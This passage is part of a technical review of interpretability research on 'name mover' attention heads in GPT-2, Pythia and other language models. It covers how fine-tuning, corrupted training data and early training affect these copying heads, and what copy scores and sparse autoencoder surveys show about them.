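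The value fetchers' own weights may not explain the whole improvement, because their outputs also depend on where they attend, which depends on earlier heads that track the object's position. Transferring the outputs of some of those earlier heads also raised accuracy substantially. A search for new circuits in the two arithmetic models found 175 heads in each, including all or nearly all of the original 72. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have kept the old heads and added others with the same functions.

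*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) also found that components change less than the connections between them. On three mathematical tasks, the circuit's connections changed at two to three times the rate of its heads and MLPs, and both rates fell as fine-tuning went on.

### Fine-tuning on correct and corrupted IOI sentences

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 IOI sentences. The average logit difference rose from about 3.5 to 11.6 after three passes through the data and 26.8 after a hundred. Most of the gain came from the original circuit. Newly added heads contributed 2.2 of the new circuit's 11.5 after three passes, and 0.4 of 26.7 after a hundred.

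The movers became more selective. Head 9.9, for instance, attended less to the repeated name and wrote more strongly in the direction of the correct name. Even the negative movers, which work against the correct answer, became stronger.

Head 10.10, a backup mover in the original model, became a main mover. Its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8 after three passes, and its attention and output began to resemble those of the original movers. So training can turn a backup into a main mover, as the self-repair explanation requires. But 9.9 was growing stronger at the same time, so 10.10 didn't take over from a failing head. The model's self-repair after 9.9 was ablated also increased during much of the fine-tuning, and Chhabra and colleagues think additional backup movers may be the reason.

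They then fine-tuned the original model on three sets of deliberately corrupted sentences.

| Corruption | Example | What happened to the heads |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated name as the answer | "... Mark gave flowers to Stephanie" | Inhibition heads turned the movers away from both names, and the movers stopped copying the right one |
| The repeated name as the answer | "... Mark gave flowers to Mark" | Movers raised the repeated name and lowered the right one |
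| A new name in place of the second mention of the subject | "... Tim gave flowers to Rebecca" | No noticeable change |

When the answer is an unrelated name, the problem seems to start with the inhibition heads, so the movers may still be able to copy a name if they attend to it. Chhabra and colleagues measured the movers' output on real prompts, where a head can't copy a name it doesn't attend to. A copy score, which assumes full attention to the name, would help show whether the movers have lost the ability to copy or only fail to attend to the name.

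The repeated name had a more drastic effect. After five passes, the average logit difference was −11.06, so the model scored the repeated name far above the other name. Head 9.9 still had a large effect, but it now favoured the wrong name. The negative movers also reversed, lowering the repeated name's score. Head 8.11, which copies letters in the acronym task and isn't in the original IOI circuit, began to copy the repeated name.

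In Pythia-160M, different heads took over the role of name mover. Here, the same head stayed important, but its effect on the answer reversed. A stable list of important heads therefore doesn't show that a circuit still works the same way.

Both kinds of damage were reversible. When Chhabra and colleagues retrained the corrupted models on correct sentences, head 9.9 copied the right name again, and more strongly than in the original model. The new circuits were similar to the original one, with some additional heads, and reproduced about 95% of the models' performance. The researchers found the same pattern of strengthening, damage and recovery on the greater-than task.

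The original heads may have recovered so easily partly because the training was so short. At about 16 tokens per sentence, a hundred passes through the data amount to roughly 10 million tokens, while two neighbouring Pythia checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart. The corrupted models' weights probably stayed close to the originals, which would make the old heads the easiest to restore. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether the same heads would still be movers after billions of tokens of further training.

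## Can copying heads make a model worse early in training?

A head that copies names helps on IOI only if something directs it to the correct name. Early in training, Pythia models have heads that copy names but no reliable way to rule out the repeated name. They do worse on IOI than random guessing for a short period.

Dahiya and Blondin measured how often each checkpoint gives the right name a higher logit than the repeated one. Guessing would score 50%. All three of their main models started near that level, fell well below it and then recovered.

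| Model | Lowest accuracy | Training step | Logit difference at that step | Logit difference at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 31.7% | 2,000 | −0.75 | 3.79 |
| Pythia-410M | 29.3% | 2,000 | −0.70 | 3.09 |
| Pythia-1B | 36.3% | 1,000 | −0.54 | 3.23 |

They call the lowest point the floor. Pythia-160M was still getting better at predicting ordinary text at that point in training. Its average loss (a measure of prediction error) on a sample from the training corpus fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000.

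At the lowest point of the dip, Pythia-160M assigns an average probability of 2.4% to the repeated name and 1.2% to the right name, and some other word ranks first on nearly 99% of prompts. So the dip is a change in the preference between two names that are both still unlikely.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained five sizes of Pythia nine times each, with different starting weights and data order. Dahiya and Blondin used these models to check that the dip isn't peculiar to one run. Accuracy fell below 50% in all nine 160M runs, with lows from 14.7% to 36.3% and an average of 27.7%. Replacing the second "John" with a new name raised the logit difference in every run. The researchers didn't look for copying heads in these models, so the explanation for the dip has been replicated much less widely than the dip itself.

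### Where the harmful information is

The researchers first looked for the position in the prompt that causes the wrong preference. In Pythia-160M, they replaced the residual stream at S2 in layers 3 to 5 with its value from a prompt that has a different name there. At the floor, this raised the logit difference by 0.95, enough to make the model favor the right name on average. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered it by 4.12.

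Random vectors of the same length had almost identical effects (+0.92 and −4.13). The effects therefore come from losing the original information at S2 rather than from the name that replaces it. Similar replacements at S1, IO and the word after S1 also changed the logit difference, but each changed it in the same direction at both checkpoints.

### Heads that copy the repeated name

Dahiya and Blondin looked for the heads responsible by replacing each head's output in turn. They selected a head if replacing its output raised both the right name's probability and that name's lead over the repeated name and an unrelated one. In Pythia-160M, 21 of the 144 heads met both criteria.

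They then tested these heads together on new prompts by replacing each head's output at END with its average over prompts in which no name repeats. The average matters because an output from a single prompt could carry some other name, and that competing name alone could improve the result.

The logit difference at the floor rose by 0.80 in Pythia-160M, 0.29 in Pythia-410M and 0.38 in Pythia-1B. It also rose by 0.18 in a separately trained 160M model with more frequent checkpoints, although the 95% interval for that increase only just excludes zero.

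Because the researchers selected heads for being harmful, they also built 200 comparison sets of heads from the same layers, matched on where they attend and what they write. In the official Pythia-160M, the selected heads raised the logit difference by 1.09, while no comparison set raised it by more than 0.06 on the same prompts. In the separately trained model, the best comparison set raised it almost as much as the selected heads did (both about 0.32), so the evidence that these particular heads matter is weaker there.

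These results show that the heads are harmful, but not that they copy names. The heads might instead raise the score of any name that the model has marked as a repeat. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers left the prompt unchanged and replaced only the values that the selected heads read at the first "John" with values from a prompt that had another name there. "John" still appeared twice, so heads that respond to repetition should still have raised its score.

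Instead, the heads switched to the substituted name. In Pythia-160M, John's logit fell by 2.03 and the substituted name's rose by 2.26. The logits moved in the same directions in the other three models, but by smaller amounts. This is the best evidence that the heads copy the name they read at S1.

In a further test, two mentions of a name raised its logit by less than the sum of the increases from each mention alone, so there was no sign of an extra effect from repetition. This fits a simple explanation of the dip, in which the heads copy names fairly indiscriminately and raise the logit of "John" more because it appears more often.

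### The growth of a suppressing head

Dahiya and Blondin next asked what changes when the models recover. In each fully trained model, they looked for the head that lowered the logit difference most when they replaced its output with its average. These were heads 8.9 in Pythia-160M, 12.12 in Pythia-410M and 11.0 in Pythia-1B. All three attend from END to S2 and lower the repeated name's score, like the helpful negative movers that other researchers found in trained Pythia models.

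The researchers then examined the same heads at earlier points in training. Head 8.9 was almost inactive at the low point and changed abruptly within the next thousand steps.

| Training step | Attention of 8.9 from END to S2 | Output in the direction of the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1% | −0.02 |
| 2,000 (floor) | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.34 |
| 5,000 | 69.2% | −4.59 |
| 143,000 (end) | 93.4% | −6.22 |

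The timing fits the recovery, but many other parts of the model were changing too. To test for a causal link, the researchers copied the head's fully trained weights into the same head in the early model, at the point when performance was lowest, and left the rest of that model unchanged. The transplanted head therefore computed its output from the early model's activations.

| Model | Accuracy before transplant | Accuracy after transplant | Logit difference after transplant | Share of the gap to the finished model closed |
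|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 31.7% | 68.7% | 0.85 | 35% |
| Pythia-410M | 29.3% | 89.3% | 1.88 | 68% |
| Pythia-1B | 36.3% | 81.0% | 0.98 | 41% |

Transplanting one head's later weights is therefore enough to reverse the average preference at all three sizes, while transplanting eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 11% of the gap. Multiplying the early suppressing head's output by 16 left accuracy below 50% in both models tested, so the early head is not just a weak version of the later one.

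The transplant works only if the early model already contains some cue that the finished head can use to find S2. One possible cue is the repetition of the name. *Detection Without Suppression* (2026), an earlier account of the same dip, reports that during the dip a simple classifier could tell with 99% accuracy, from the vector at S2, whether the name was a repeat. Accuracy was already about 89% before the model had any training, so much of this information requires no learning.

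The other candidate is recency, since S2 is always the last name to appear in an IOI prompt. Recency may well contribute, because head 8.9 in the fully trained Pythia-160M still gave S2 68% of its attention, down from 93%, when Dahiya and Blondin removed the first MLP's information about the repetition.

The recovery also does not depend on the suppressing head alone. Without that head, the finished models still choose the right name on 78%, 90% and 99% of prompts. In Pythia-410M, adding the later weights of eight heads that promote the right name raised the share of the gap closed from 68% to 88%. According to *Detection Without Suppression*, the inhibition heads also have little measurable effect during the dip, though they eventually contribute far more to the logit difference than the name movers do.

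### A copying head is not an algorithm

Copying and choosing what to copy are therefore separate abilities, and in these models they develop at different times. At the checkpoint where Pythia-160M does worst on IOI, four of the five heads that most favor the repeated name look like ordinary copying heads, because they attend to the name and write in its direction. The model prefers the wrong answer two times in three at this checkpoint, yet a test for copying alone would detect the last step of the IOI circuit.

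This is a practical reason to separate claims about roles from claims about algorithms. It also supports the causal check that Tigges and colleagues added to their copying test, because ablating the early copying heads as a group raises the logit difference at the floor instead of lowering it.

The early copying heads may later become the name movers, once other heads direct them to the right name. Head 4.6 makes this plausible because it is one of the 21 selected heads and serves as a name mover for part of Pythia-160M's training. It takes on that role at almost exactly the point where the model reaches its floor. Replacing the 21 heads also goes from helping the model to hurting it later in training, so the group as a whole becomes useful.

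But Dahiya and Blondin did not show that these are the same heads as the later name movers. The group's change of sign could come from a few of its members, and the copying heads in the separately trained model followed a different course. The set of heads that act as induction heads also changes a lot after it first appears. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, identified induction heads at ten checkpoints in each of three models with about a billion active parameters. The sets found when the circuit first formed had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.29 to 0.33 with the final sets. To settle the question for name movers, researchers would need to track each early copying head's copy score and its effect on the answer.

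### Other models and tasks

Dahiya and Blondin looked for similar reversals in two GPT-2 small models that Stanford researchers had trained independently, in OLMo-1B, and on the greater-than task in Pythia. Each time, they replaced information about the repeated name or, for the greater-than task, the starting year, and measured whether the model's preference for a right answer rose or fell.

| Setting | What they replaced | Effect early in training | Effect at the end |
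|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first run | Output of the first MLP | +1.12 | −4.08 |
| GPT-2 small, second run | Output of the first MLP | +1.47 | −4.61 |
| OLMo-1B | Residual stream at S2 | +0.04 | −5.14 |
| Greater-than, three Pythia sizes | Residual stream at the last two digits of the year | +0.08 to +0.32 | −0.67 to −0.74 |

The greater-than effects are differences in probability, so their sizes can't be compared with the others. The early effect in OLMo is very small, although its interval excludes zero.

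The GPT-2 runs are the closest match to Pythia because the researchers also traced a suppressing head in each run. Replacing that head at step 1,500 changed almost nothing, but replacing it at the end of training lowered the logit difference by 1.93 in one run and 1.51 in the other. The head was 10.10 in the first run and 10.7 in the second, so the same order of development appeared in different heads.

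The greater-than task shows that the reversal can happen without a dip. Pythia-410M already answered 55% of these prompts correctly when the information about the year was still harmful. Subject-verb agreement showed no reversal, since replacing the distracting noun had a small positive effect throughout training.

Dahiya and Blondin claim only that these results show a recurring pattern, in which information that makes a model worse early in training becomes useful once other parts of the model have developed. They do not infer one shared circuit. This caution is right, because the Pythia models are the only ones in which they tested whether heads copy the repeated name.

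They also don't explain why copying comes first. Copy suppression, as McDougall and colleagues describe it, acts on words the model already predicts, so training might not develop it until the model starts predicting repeated names.

The balance of the training data could matter too. Dahiya and Blondin trained tiny models on sequences of three symbols. In 90 to 98% of the examples, the answer was the last symbol. In the rest, the last symbol repeated the first and the answer was the middle one. All ten models temporarily fell below chance on the rarer examples, and in nine of them the effect of replacing the repeated symbol reversed. A common copying rule with a rare exception is enough to produce a dip, but this doesn't show that one caused the dip in Pythia.

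### Does the dip conflict with a stable circuit?

Heads that first hurt the model and later help it can be consistent with the stable algorithm that Tigges and colleagues found, because the two studies mostly describe different periods of training.

Tigges and colleagues measured stability only after the circuit had formed. They describe circuits from early checkpoints, when the model still does the task poorly, as "generally not meaningful". The floors at steps 1,000 and 2,000 occurred while the name movers were still forming.

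A circuit can therefore be stable once formed even if some of its parts made the right answer less likely beforehand. The rise in copy scores while the circuit forms does not by itself show that the model is learning IOI, because heads that copy the wrong name can also raise those scores.

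## Is "name mover" an accurate label?

Early in training, Pythia has heads that copy names but make the model worse at IOI, so a head can pass a copying test without doing what the label "name mover" suggests. For fully trained models, the label also raises the questions of whether these heads copy names in particular or researchers only happened to test them on names, and whether copying is all they do.

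The label "name mover" is too narrow in GPT-2 medium, where heads such as 15.14 and 16.15 also copy colors. Merullo and colleagues call them mover heads instead. But these heads may not copy every word, or copy all words equally well.

### Names, colors and ordinary words

The bias of head 19.15 towards "brown" is one example of uneven copying. It could have caused at most about half of the model's errors on the colored-objects task, assuming the three colors on the second list are drawn evenly from the eight available. The model always chose a color from that list, and "brown" would be on it but wrong in about a quarter of prompts (3/8 × 2/3), or 250 out of 1,000, while the model made 504 errors. Even so, a head that simply copied whatever its query pointed to would not favor one color this much.

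Elhelo and Geva made a broader comparison using a list of names and a list of words sampled from the 10,000 most frequent in English. For each list, they used the model weights to check how often each head would promote the same word it read. In all six models they studied, more heads passed this test for names than for ordinary words. The table shows three of the models.

| Model | Heads that copy names | Heads that copy ordinary words | Best score on names | Best score on ordinary words |
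|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 23 | 9 | 65% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3 | 2 | 71% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 14 | 1 | 83% | 22% |

By this test, one head in the largest Llama model copies 83% of names, but no head in that model copies more than 22% of ordinary words. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that name-copying heads copy anything they attend to.

Part of the gap may come from spelling, though. The test requires the identical token to rank among the top three in Llama, whose vocabulary contains many versions of common words, such as "water", "Water" and "WATER". A head that read "water" and promoted several other versions would fail. Pythia has a much smaller vocabulary and a smaller gap, which fits this explanation, but the gap doesn't disappear.

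Elhelo and Geva also removed the heads with the highest name-copying scores from Pythia 12B. Accuracy on a name-copying task fell from 100% to 24%, while removing random heads had no effect. Average accuracy on the control tasks rose from 90% to 92%. However, the researchers had chosen control tasks that shared fewer than 15% of the name-copying heads, so the result can't show whether these heads specialize in names or also matter for copying other words.

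### What the copy score leaves out

The copy score assumes full attention to the name, so it doesn't measure how often a head attends there. Elhelo and Geva's results give some idea of how much this matters. They compared each head's name-copying score, computed from the weights, with its output on short prompts such as "This is a document about" followed by a name. They measured that output both with the head's attention restricted to the name and with its usual attention.

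| Model | Correlation when the head attends only to the name | Correlation with normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.94 | 0.89 |

In Pythia, a head's weights are much worse at predicting what it does once it attends normally. They predict this better in Llama, but only three of the roughly 1,000 heads in the 8B model pass the name-copying test, so a few high scores could account for much of the correlation there. The researchers also measured the output at the position of the name itself, whereas a mover on IOI has to find a name earlier in the text.

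The copy score has another, less discussed limitation. It uses the vector at the name's position just after the first MLP, but head 9.9 in GPT-2 small reads that position after eight more layers have changed it. By then, the vector at "Mary" may also contain information about Mary's place in the sentence or the kind of text. If 9.9 passes on some of that information, the copy score can't detect it.

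There is also no agreed threshold for how often a head must copy names to be called a name mover. Under the lenient threshold used for Pythia, a head that copies just over 10% of names can get the same label as head 9.9, which copies nearly all of them.

### What do the movers do in ordinary text?

Tigges and colleagues describe the behaviour of name movers as "specific to IOI-type tasks", a claim that can be tested only on ordinary text. Two studies have examined GPT-2 small's positive name movers on ordinary text, but neither measured how much of a head's effect its proposed behaviour explains, as McDougall and colleagues did for copy suppression in negative mover 10.7.

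Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, surveyed all 144 heads. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of "features", using only a few at a time. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a question or a repeated word. The researchers trained one autoencoder on the combined head outputs of each layer, so every feature has a separate slice for each head. They calculated head $k$'s share of feature $i$ from the lengths of these slices:

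$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

Suppose the slice for 9.9 has length 3, the slice for 9.6 has length 1, and the other ten heads in the layer each have a slice of length 0.1. The lengths add up to 5, so 9.9 has a 60% share of the feature.

For each head, the researchers read examples of the ten features in which it had the largest share. They summarised 9.9 as "Copying, usually names, with some induction". Heads 9.9 and 9.6 were also the top contributors to features that strongly promote a name from earlier in the text. These features appeared often, even in small random samples from the later layers.

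This is good evidence that copying names is part of what heads 9.9 and 9.6 normally do, because the researchers didn't use IOI prompts to find the features. By contrast, the features in the summary for backup mover 10.10 mostly complete words or abbreviations that begin with a capital letter, which fits its role as a letter mover on acronyms better than its role as a backup on IOI.

Few heads in the survey seemed to have a single purpose. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related, and in another eight, all but one or two were. Four heads had two clear groups of features, and the remaining 118 were more mixed. Kissane and colleagues checked one mixed head, 10.2, without the autoencoder. It mattered more than any other head in its layer both for copying digits and for completing web addresses.

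Ten features are a small sample, and a long slice doesn't mean the head uses the feature often. The autoencoders also work less well in the late layers, where the movers are. When the researchers replaced the output of these layers with the autoencoders' reconstruction, the model's predictions on IOI changed considerably. They suspect that late layers have a separate feature for each name, many of them too rare for the autoencoder to learn. The same would apply to other rare words, so the survey could easily miss some of what 9.9 copies.

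### How predictable is a mover's output?

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, approached ordinary text from another direction. Using 2 million tokens of web text, they calculated how much attention each head gives on average from one kind of token to another, and what it reads there on average. From these averages, they predicted the head's output from the tokens in a text, ignoring their order. The difference between the real output $z$ and the prediction $\hat z$ has two parts:

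$$z - \hat z = \sum_t (A_t - \hat A_t)\, v_t \;+\; \sum_t \hat A_t\, (v_t - \mu_t)$$

Here $A_t$ is the head's attention to token $t$ in this text, and $\hat A_t$ is the predicted attention. The vector $v_t$ is what the head reads from the token in this text, and $\mu_t$ is what it reads from that token on average. The first sum is the effect of unusual attention, and the second is the effect of unusual content.

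Adler and colleagues then ranked the heads in GPT-2 small by how far their average output for each kind of token differed from the prediction. Five of the 11 main and backup movers were in the top 20, versus 1.5 expected by chance. The table compares them with two induction heads.

| Head | Role on IOI | Rank out of 144 | Unusual attention | Unusual content | Induction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
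| 9.9 | Main mover | 11 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| 9.6 | Main mover | 12 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 10.6 | Backup mover | 13 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 10.0 | Main mover | 18 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 10.10 | Backup mover | 20 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 5.5 | Induction head | 9 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| 6.9 | Induction head | 15 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.92 |

Unusual attention accounts for more of the difference in the induction heads, while unusual content accounts for more of it in the movers. Adler and colleagues conclude that the movers carry information that the context has added to a token. If so, the copy score doesn't measure everything the movers do, because it uses a vector from before the context has added most of that information.

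This conclusion needs some caution. The researchers tracked only the 1,000 most frequent tokens individually and pooled the rest, probably including many names, into one group with a single average. Some of the "unusual content" could then be the ordinary difference between one rare word and another, which we would expect from a head that copies rare words. The ranking also doesn't show which words the heads attended to, so it isn't direct evidence that they were moving names.

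The induction scores are easier to interpret. They are measured on sequences of random tokens repeated twice in a row. A score of 0.45 means that head 9.9 gives, on average, 45% of its attention to the token that came after the current token's first occurrence. Hardly any of these tokens are names, so the head's attention is not limited to names. The score measures only attention, so it doesn't show whether the head also copies the random tokens.

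### Does copying mean repeating the exact word?

The label "mover" is too strict in several cases, because it suggests that the heads copy a word unchanged. The letter movers promote a different token for the same letter, and some verb-copying heads in Qwen also promote synonyms. Feucht and colleagues (2025) distinguish copying a concept from copying the literal words.

In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a model can do one without the other. They gave Qwen3-8B prompts that required it to repeat a name, such as "Q: My friend is Einstein. What is my friend's name? A:", using 100 names in five templates. Only layers in the second half of the model could retrieve the name, especially those around layer 20 and near the end.

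The researchers then stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name. The last position could still attend to it directly, so this should not have affected a model that simply copied the attended token. But almost half the time, the model gave another version of the same person's name, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien".

In two of the templates, the model often named the wrong person or gave no name. For example, it output "Mouse" instead of "Nobel". Attention from the last position to the name had fallen sharply in the late layers. When the researchers restored that attention to its earlier level, almost all the answers referred to the right person again. The other words in these templates therefore help the model select the name.

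Selection can't fully explain this, because in the other three templates the model still often gave a different version even though attention to the name barely changed. The other words must contribute something else that helps with the exact wording. They usually don't store the name themselves, except for descriptions that are true and closely tied to the person, such as "a physicist" for Einstein.

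He and colleagues studied groups of layers, not individual heads, so we can't tell whether any head in Qwen3-8B specializes in exact words. This would be easy to check for known movers by testing whether 9.9, when it attends to "Orwell", promotes only "Orwell" or "George" as well. Both would pass a copy-score test. HeadVis, a tool presented in Transformer Circuits Thread, could help answer the related question of how heads find the word. Some induction heads match words that are similar but not identical, and evidence from HeadVis suggests that they match features instead of tokens.

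### How does context select a name on IOI?

Kissane and colleagues found that the position signal in IOI depends heavily on the word "and". At the second mention of the subject, they replaced the output of the two layers that contain the main induction heads with output from other prompts. When those prompts had different names and extra text in two places, but the repeated name was on the same side of "and", 93% of the logit difference remained, on a scale where 0% is the result of deleting the output. Changing only "and" to "alongside" left 43%, and five other replacements left between 29% and 68%.

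The researchers also traced how this signal reaches mover 9.9 through inhibition head 8.6. The signal lowers 9.9's attention to the name after "and" when that name is the subject, and raises it when that name is the indirect object. So an inhibition head sometimes directs the mover's attention toward a name, much as the content gatherers do on colored objects. Eight pairs of features explain 62% of the variation in this part of the attention score.

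This supports the idea that 9.9's own weights needn't specify which name to copy. But it also shows that the head's behaviour on IOI depends on a fairly specific cue about sentence structure, which the label "name mover" leaves out. The copy score would be exactly the same without that cue.

### General copier, several jobs or a role in one circuit?

There are at least three reasonable ways to interpret a head like 9.9.

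A name mover could be a general copying head whose query directs it to the right word. In that case, it should copy almost any word about equally well, and a new task should change only where it attends. The reuse of movers for names and colors fits this, as do head 9.9's role in copying letters and its attention to repeated random tokens. Head 19.15's bias towards "brown" doesn't fit, and neither does the large gap between names and ordinary words in Elhelo and Geva's tests.

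Alternatively, copying names could be one of several functions, in which case we would expect the same head to also do things that have little to do with copying. Elhelo and Geva found additional functions in the weights of every mover they checked, and four movers in GPT-2 medium help produce the name of a country's capital. Head 1.4 in the docstring model clearly has distinct functions. But a function found in the weights may rarely matter in practice, and most of the leading features of head 9.9 seem to involve some form of copying.

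It also isn't always obvious what counts as a separate job. The top ten features of head 5.10 all track what a text is about, but the topics are unrelated. Kissane and colleagues classed the head as having several roles, but noted that it could also be called a general "context" head. Similarly, copying names and copying colors could count as one job or two.

The remaining possibility is that "name mover" describes only a position in the IOI circuit. If so, a head's function should depend on what the other heads are doing, and we shouldn't expect the label to hold outside IOI. This fits the backup movers well, because they copy mainly after an ablation. It also fits head 8.11, which can copy names but does so much more often in some prompts than in others. It fits 9.9 and 9.6 less well, because they contribute to name-copying features in text unrelated to IOI.

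The best of the three readings may differ from head to head. Head 9.9 is probably best described for now as a copying head that handles names more than other words. Heads 10.10 and 19.15 look more like heads with several functions.

To test head 9.9 more decisively, researchers could first compute its copy score for many kinds of word, using the vectors it actually receives in layer 9. They could then run the model on ordinary text, keep only the part of the head's output that copies the attended word, and measure how much of the head's effect on the predictions remains. This second measurement would be comparable to the figure for 10.7.

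### How should researchers describe these heads?

A useful description gives the model, the task, the tests and the range of inputs. If the model has checkpoints, it should also give the point in training, since head 4.6 in Pythia-160M was a name mover for only a small part of it. For 9.9, the details could look like this:

| Detail | Head 9.9 |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small, fully trained |
| Role on the task | On IOI, attends from the last position to the indirect object and raises its logit |
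| Tests | Path patching to the logits, attention on real prompts, and a copy score above 95% for names |
| Inputs | Names in 15 sentence templates |
| Evidence from other inputs | Copies capital letters in acronyms; leading features on ordinary text mostly involve copying, usually of names |

"Name mover" is a convenient short form in a paper about IOI. For claims about the whole model, "mover head, identified on IOI" is safer because it doesn't imply that the head copies only names or that it copies everything. Known exceptions, such as head 19.15's bias towards "brown", belong in the description too.
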